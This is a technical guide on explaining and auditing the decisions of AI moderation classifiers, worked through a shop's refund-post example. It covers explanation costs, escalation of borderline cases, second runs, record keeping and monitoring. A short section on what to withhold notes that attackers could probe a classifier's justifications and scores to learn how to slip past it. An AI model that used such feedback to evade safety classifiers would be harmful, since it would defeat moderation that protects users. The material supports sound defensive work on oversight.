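A long prose trace is harder to dispute than a table, partly because readers can't easily tell which of its steps affected the result. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this on mathematics problems. They stopped a trace after each step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as before. The importance of a step is the change it makes:

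A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the problem and the trace so far, and a is the next step. V is the probability of reaching that final answer from s, and Q is that probability after the model adds a.

In one geometry problem, the model's trace contained two sentences about a possible mistake, which look equally important on the page. The probability didn't change after the first. After the second, the model found a sign error in the position of a point, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the traces identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model for the task helped a good deal with traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with those that ended in a right one.

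The method has the same limit as resampling a whole trace. If the probability is already 95% at the first step, the answer is predictable, but the model may still need to write reasoning to reach it. All 50 continuations contain reasoning of their own, so they don't test whether the model could reach the answer without it.

People may also find a trace consistent with its label without finding it very helpful. In the meme study by Mei and colleagues, human evaluators judged that the redesigned model's explanation supported its label in every case they checked, but they rated the explanations only 2.2 out of 4 for helping them understand why a meme was hateful or harmless. A model with more standard training scored 1.6.

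A moderator can use the rule to work out how much each entry in the table of requests matters. The total is two and the limit is three, so changing any "no" to "yes" would change the correct label. Message 4 is the only "no" that anyone could seriously dispute.

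## Choosing when to explain, what it costs and what to show

A table like the one for the counting rule is worth producing when someone disputes a label. Producing one for every message would take far more compute than labelling the messages, and hardly anyone would read the results.

While testing REALGUARD, Liu and colleagues timed it and three other classifiers of eight billion parameters on batches of eight messages. The times per message were:

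| Classifier | Label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 33.8 ms | 1,158.8 ms more |
| ThinkGuard | 37.5 ms | 1,453.1 ms more |
| REALGUARD | 56.8 ms | 245.2 ms more |
| GuardReasoner | 792.0 ms | included, because it reasons before every label |

REALGUARD generates explanations fastest partly because its decoder is a much smaller model. Its output is also shorter, averaging about 122 tokens, compared with 235 for YuFeng-XGuard and 433 for ThinkGuard.

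### A budget for a million messages

Suppose an operator checks a million messages a day with YuFeng-XGuard and flags 2% of them. The machine time is:

- Labels for all messages: 1,000,000 × 0.0338 s, or 9.4 hours.
- Explanations for the 20,000 flagged messages: 20,000 × 1.1588 s, or 6.4 hours more.
- Explanations for every message: 1,000,000 × 1.1588 s, or 322 hours on top of the labels.

One machine could therefore label everything and explain every flag in under 16 hours. GuardReasoner would take 220 hours and so need ten machines. Explaining every message with YuFeng-XGuard would take even longer, but writing explanations after the label takes less time if fewer than about 65% of messages need one.

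REALGUARD would need 17.1 hours to label everything and explain the flags, slightly more than YuFeng-XGuard, because its labels take longer. It becomes the faster of the two once the operator explains more than about 2.5% of messages. If explanation time is proportional to text length, stopping YuFeng-XGuard's explanations after 80 tokens would cut the time spent on them from 6.4 hours to about 2.2.

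These calculations assume that every batch is full, but requests for explanations tend to arrive one at a time. Islam and colleagues found that reconstructing LR-GUARD's reasoning on an H100 chip added 84 ms per message in batches of 50, but 2.3 seconds for a message processed alone. An operator can answer urgent requests immediately and save the others for a nightly batch.

The ratio also varies between systems. In tests by Kazemi Rad and colleagues, DynaGuard took 2.34 seconds per case without reasoning and 6.73 with it, less than three times as long. So operators should time their own classifier on their own machines before choosing a design.

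### Which explanation for which case

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a division of labour in which language models handle easy cases quickly and give human experts detailed reasons in hard ones. The shop could apply this idea in four steps:

1. For every flag, send the prepared message for the cited rule.
2. For messages in the review queue, mark the words that raised the score.
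3. When somebody asks for more, have the classifier write a sentence, and check it before anyone reads it.
4. For appeals and borderline scores, run the message again in reasoning mode.

With invented volumes for the operator that checks a million messages, the extra machine time might be:

| Explanation | Cases a day | Machine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared message | 20,000 | close to 0 |
| Marked words | 2,000 | 0.8 |
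| Written sentence | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Run in reasoning mode | 10,300 | 2.3 |

The whole day, including labels, then takes 12.8 hours. The last row uses GuardReasoner's speed and assumes 300 appeals and 10,000 borderline messages.

Marking words by leave-one-out deletion is slow. A 41-word reply needs 41 extra runs, or about 1.4 seconds at YuFeng-XGuard's speed, which is longer than generating a one-sentence explanation. This is a good reason to mark words only when a moderator will look at them. Similarly, *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) retrieves the training examples most similar to a message only for human audits, because the search takes 29 ms and its fast label takes only 39 ms.

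OpenAI also works in stages. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and a reasoning model then reviews it. Even so, in some recent launches OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning.

### Choosing the borderline cases

*SingGuard* describes a classifier that decides for itself when to reason. It starts with "safe" or "unsafe" and calculates its confidence from the probabilities of those two labels alone:

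s = p(chosen label) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

If s reaches a threshold, the classifier stops. Otherwise it checks each rule in writing and gives a reviewed answer. This hybrid mode took 0.67 seconds per case on average, compared with 7.28 seconds for reasoning every time. On 2,000 cases with changing policies, it was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 74.2% for reasoning every time and 72.0% for no reasoning. When the hybrid mode is confident, it outputs only the label, so the shop's software would have no rule number to look up. For flagged messages, the shop would have to let the classifier continue until it has given the rule number.

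Low confidence is a useful guide to where the mistakes are. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 17.2% of a fast classifier's labels were wrong overall, but only 5.5% of the more confident half were, which implies that about 29% of the less confident half were wrong.

Few operators can recheck half their messages, and rechecking fewer will miss more mistakes. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), which studies models that score AI answers, slow reasoning would have corrected 1,523 of the fast mistakes. The confidence test sent 1,459 of these (96%) to slow reasoning, but only by sending about 61% of all cases there. COGNIT-Guard escalated only 7 of 130 queries in a small live test, and an operator with a similar rate shouldn't expect to catch 96% of the correctable mistakes.

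The shop can choose its borderline range from reviewed messages. In its calibration table, moderators rejected 48% of flags with scores between 0.5 and 0.7, so those scores are an obvious place to start. The borderline range should also include scores just below the threshold, where the classifier may have missed violations. Appeals should get a second look whatever the score.

### A second run is a second opinion

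Suppose the seller appeals a week after the software removed the refund post. The shop reruns the classifier on the post with reasoning on. The new label is "violation, rule 2", and the trace lists the order's age as 75 days and the limit as 60. The shop could easily send the seller this trace as the reason for the removal.

But the trace didn't exist when the software removed the post. If the first run flagged the post only because of the word "refund", the arithmetic in the second run doesn't explain the removal. The shop can truthfully tell the seller that a second check also found a violation, and give that check's reasons as the reasons for the second finding only.

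The second run should start from the policy and the message, without the first label. *SingGuard* warns that a model's first label can become "overly sticky", so that the reasoning after it justifies the label instead of checking the message against the rules. The paper changes the training to weaken this effect, but a fresh run avoids showing the model the label.

Agreement between the runs is worth less than it seems if both make the same mistakes. Moderators confirmed 81% of the shop's flags with scores above 0.9. Suppose the second run recognises 85% of the real violations among them. The table shows the probability that a flagged message really is a violation, first if the second run repeats only 15% of the first run's false alarms, and then if it repeats 70%:

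| Second run's label | Repeats 15% of false alarms | Repeats 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 96% | 84% |
| Pass | 43% | 68% |

In the right-hand column, agreement raises the probability that the first label is right only from 81% to 84%. When the second run disagrees, the first label is still right about two times in three. The shop can find out which column fits it better by running the second check on flags that moderators have already reviewed.

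### When the two runs disagree

The shop shouldn't automatically accept the label that came with reasoning. Near the end of AdaGuard's training, when the direct and reasoned labels differed, the reasoned one was right only about 58% of the time for the Gemma version and 53% for the Nemotron version. These figures come from rules the models had judged difficult, but most borderline cases are difficult too.

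According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, fast classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform its reasoning model.

The shop could use these rules:

| First run | Second run | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Violation, rule 2 | Violation, rule 2 | Keep the label. If there is an appeal, a moderator still decides it. |
| Violation, rule 2 | Violation, rule 3 | Keep the block, hold back the prepared message and ask a moderator which rule applies. |
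| Violation, rule 2 | Pass | Send the case to a moderator. |
| Pass, borderline score | Violation | Hold the message and send the case to a moderator. |

A customer in a chat can't wait an hour for a moderator, so the bot can reply in the meantime that a colleague will confirm the refund. The shop shouldn't rerun the classifier until two labels match, because with enough runs it could get support for either answer.

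The moderator should read the message, the rule and the order record before opening the trace. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which AI explanations made people more likely to agree with a model whether or not it was right. Once the moderator has decided, the seller should receive the moderator's reasons.

### What to record

The shop can't explain a label a week later unless it knows exactly what produced it. For the refund post, a useful record would be:

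> Input: full text of the post and the customer's question; order dated March 31
> Classifier: version 3.1, direct-inference mode
> Policy: version 12, with the rules in their original order
> Output on June 14: violation, rule 2; score 0.94; threshold 0.5
> Explanation on June 21: sentence written after the label by version 3.1; quotes and dates checked
> Second run on June 22: version 3.1, reasoning mode; violation, rule 2
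> Moderator on June 22: violation, rule 2; order 75 days old on June 14

The policy entry should point to the exact text, because wording and order can affect the label even when the meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case that a model labelled unsafe in all four runs under the original policy. The label changed to safe when an exception unrelated to the case moved to the front of the policy. Across the models in the study, 18% to 43% of changed labels were on clear cases like this one. The paper treats these figures as upper limits, because moving a clause can change which duty seems most important.

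If the classifier checks a reply while the bot is still writing it, the record must contain the text up to the point where the classifier intervened, because testing the complete answer later would explain a label for a different input. The fast classifier in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* checks after every sentence. Of the harmful answers it stopped, it stopped half within the first 7% of the text.

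An explanation decoder also needs the classifier's vectors. The shop can store them or recompute them later from the same input, but recomputing requires the exact version of the classifier that gave the label. If the shop doesn't store the vectors, it can offer this kind of explanation only while it keeps that version.

These records contain private conversations and sometimes harmful material. Liu and colleagues recommend access controls, secure storage, privacy protections and safeguards for the people who read the records. Quoting the offending words in a Rule 3 case would repeat the leaked address, so the software should replace the address with "a customer's address" in anything it sends outside the review team.

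### Wording that fits the evidence

The word "because" needs the most care. "We removed your post because the order was more than 60 days old" is a claim about what caused the removal, and a rule number doesn't support it. The shop could match its wording to what it knows:

| What the shop has | What it can write |
|---|---|
| A rule number | "Our software flagged this post under rule 2." |
| A deletion test on this message | "Without the word 'refund', the score fell from 0.94 to 0.09." (moderators only) |
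| A sentence written after the label | "Possible reason, generated after the decision: the order is from March." |
| A second run | "A second automated check also found a violation, for these reasons." |
| A moderator's review | "A member of staff upheld the removal because the order was 75 days old." |

The last sentence can use "because" if the moderator decided for that reason. None of these examples contains "the AI recognised" or "the system understood", which would suggest that somebody had examined how the classifier worked.

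A label such as "possible reason" is honest, but people may ignore it, so the evidence should appear beside the generated sentence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a user study on fact-checking in which people often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Explanations didn't make participants rely too much on the AI in that study, although earlier studies had conflicting results. For the refund post, the moderator's screen should show the order record first, then the marked words, then the generated sentence.

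Raw reasoning traces are a poor choice of explanation to show users. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI warns that its model's reasoning can include "hallucinated content" that doesn't reflect the policy. A seller who reads an invented rule in a trace might reasonably take it as the shop's official position.

### What to withhold

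Kazemi Rad and colleagues warn that attackers could study a classifier's written justifications to find its limits and get better at tricking it. Scores, thresholds and the effect of each word are the riskiest details to show, because someone who receives them after every attempt can see whether each change brings the message closer to passing. Users don't need any of these to correct a message or appeal.

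How much more to withhold depends on the rule. If a seller learns that promising a late refund triggers rule 2 and stops promising late refunds, the shop has got what it wanted. But someone who learns what triggers a fraud rule may change only the wording and continue the fraud. In that case, the shop can still give the rule and a general reason for the removal, but withhold the signals that helped it detect the fraud. It can also limit how many automated explanations an account receives in a day, without limiting access to a human reviewer.

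The shop can give the bot more detail than it gives customers, because the bot has no reason to evade the rules. But customers may be able to get the bot to repeat its feedback, so the shop should also leave scores and detection methods out of that feedback.

### What to monitor

The shop should track several rates separately for each rule, since a fault in rule 2 could disappear in an overall average:

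- The share of messages flagged, and the share with borderline scores.
- How often moderators reverse the label, and how often they keep it but change the rule.
- How often a second run disagrees with the first.
- How often a written explanation fails the software's checks or contradicts its label.
- How often the bot's corrected reply passes the classifier, and how often a moderator agrees that it should.

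These figures come mostly from messages that somebody had a reason to examine. The shop also needs a random sample of confident labels, including passes, because a confidence test can't find the classifier's confident mistakes. If moderators read 300 such labels and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, which would be 10,000 mistakes in a million messages.

Retraining the classifier or editing the policy calls for a new faithfulness test regardless of the rates, and so does changing the explanation decoder, the instruction or the output format, or adding a language or type of product. *SingGuard* cautions that confidence scores may become unreliable when the incoming messages change, so the shop should recheck its borderline range at the same time.

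The shop has to separate real changes in the rates from chance. Suppose moderators normally reverse 10% of flags under rule 2 and review 400 a month. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. An alarm set at two standard errors would go off by chance about once in 20 checks, which is too often for an operator that tracks 30 rates. With the alarm set at three standard errors, a reversal rate of 14.5% in this example, checking 30 rates monthly would produce roughly one false alarm a year.

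When an alarm goes off, moderators should first read some of the new reversals, because a higher rate may have an ordinary cause, such as a postal strike that makes many parcels late. If they find no such cause, the shop can repeat the deletion, rule-removal and remedy tests on its 200 saved cases and on a fresh sample of recent ones. At about 30 runs per case, the saved set needs about 6,000 runs, which would take YuFeng-XGuard less than four minutes. Until it has the results, the shop can drop the generated sentences and go back to "Our software flagged this post under rule 2".
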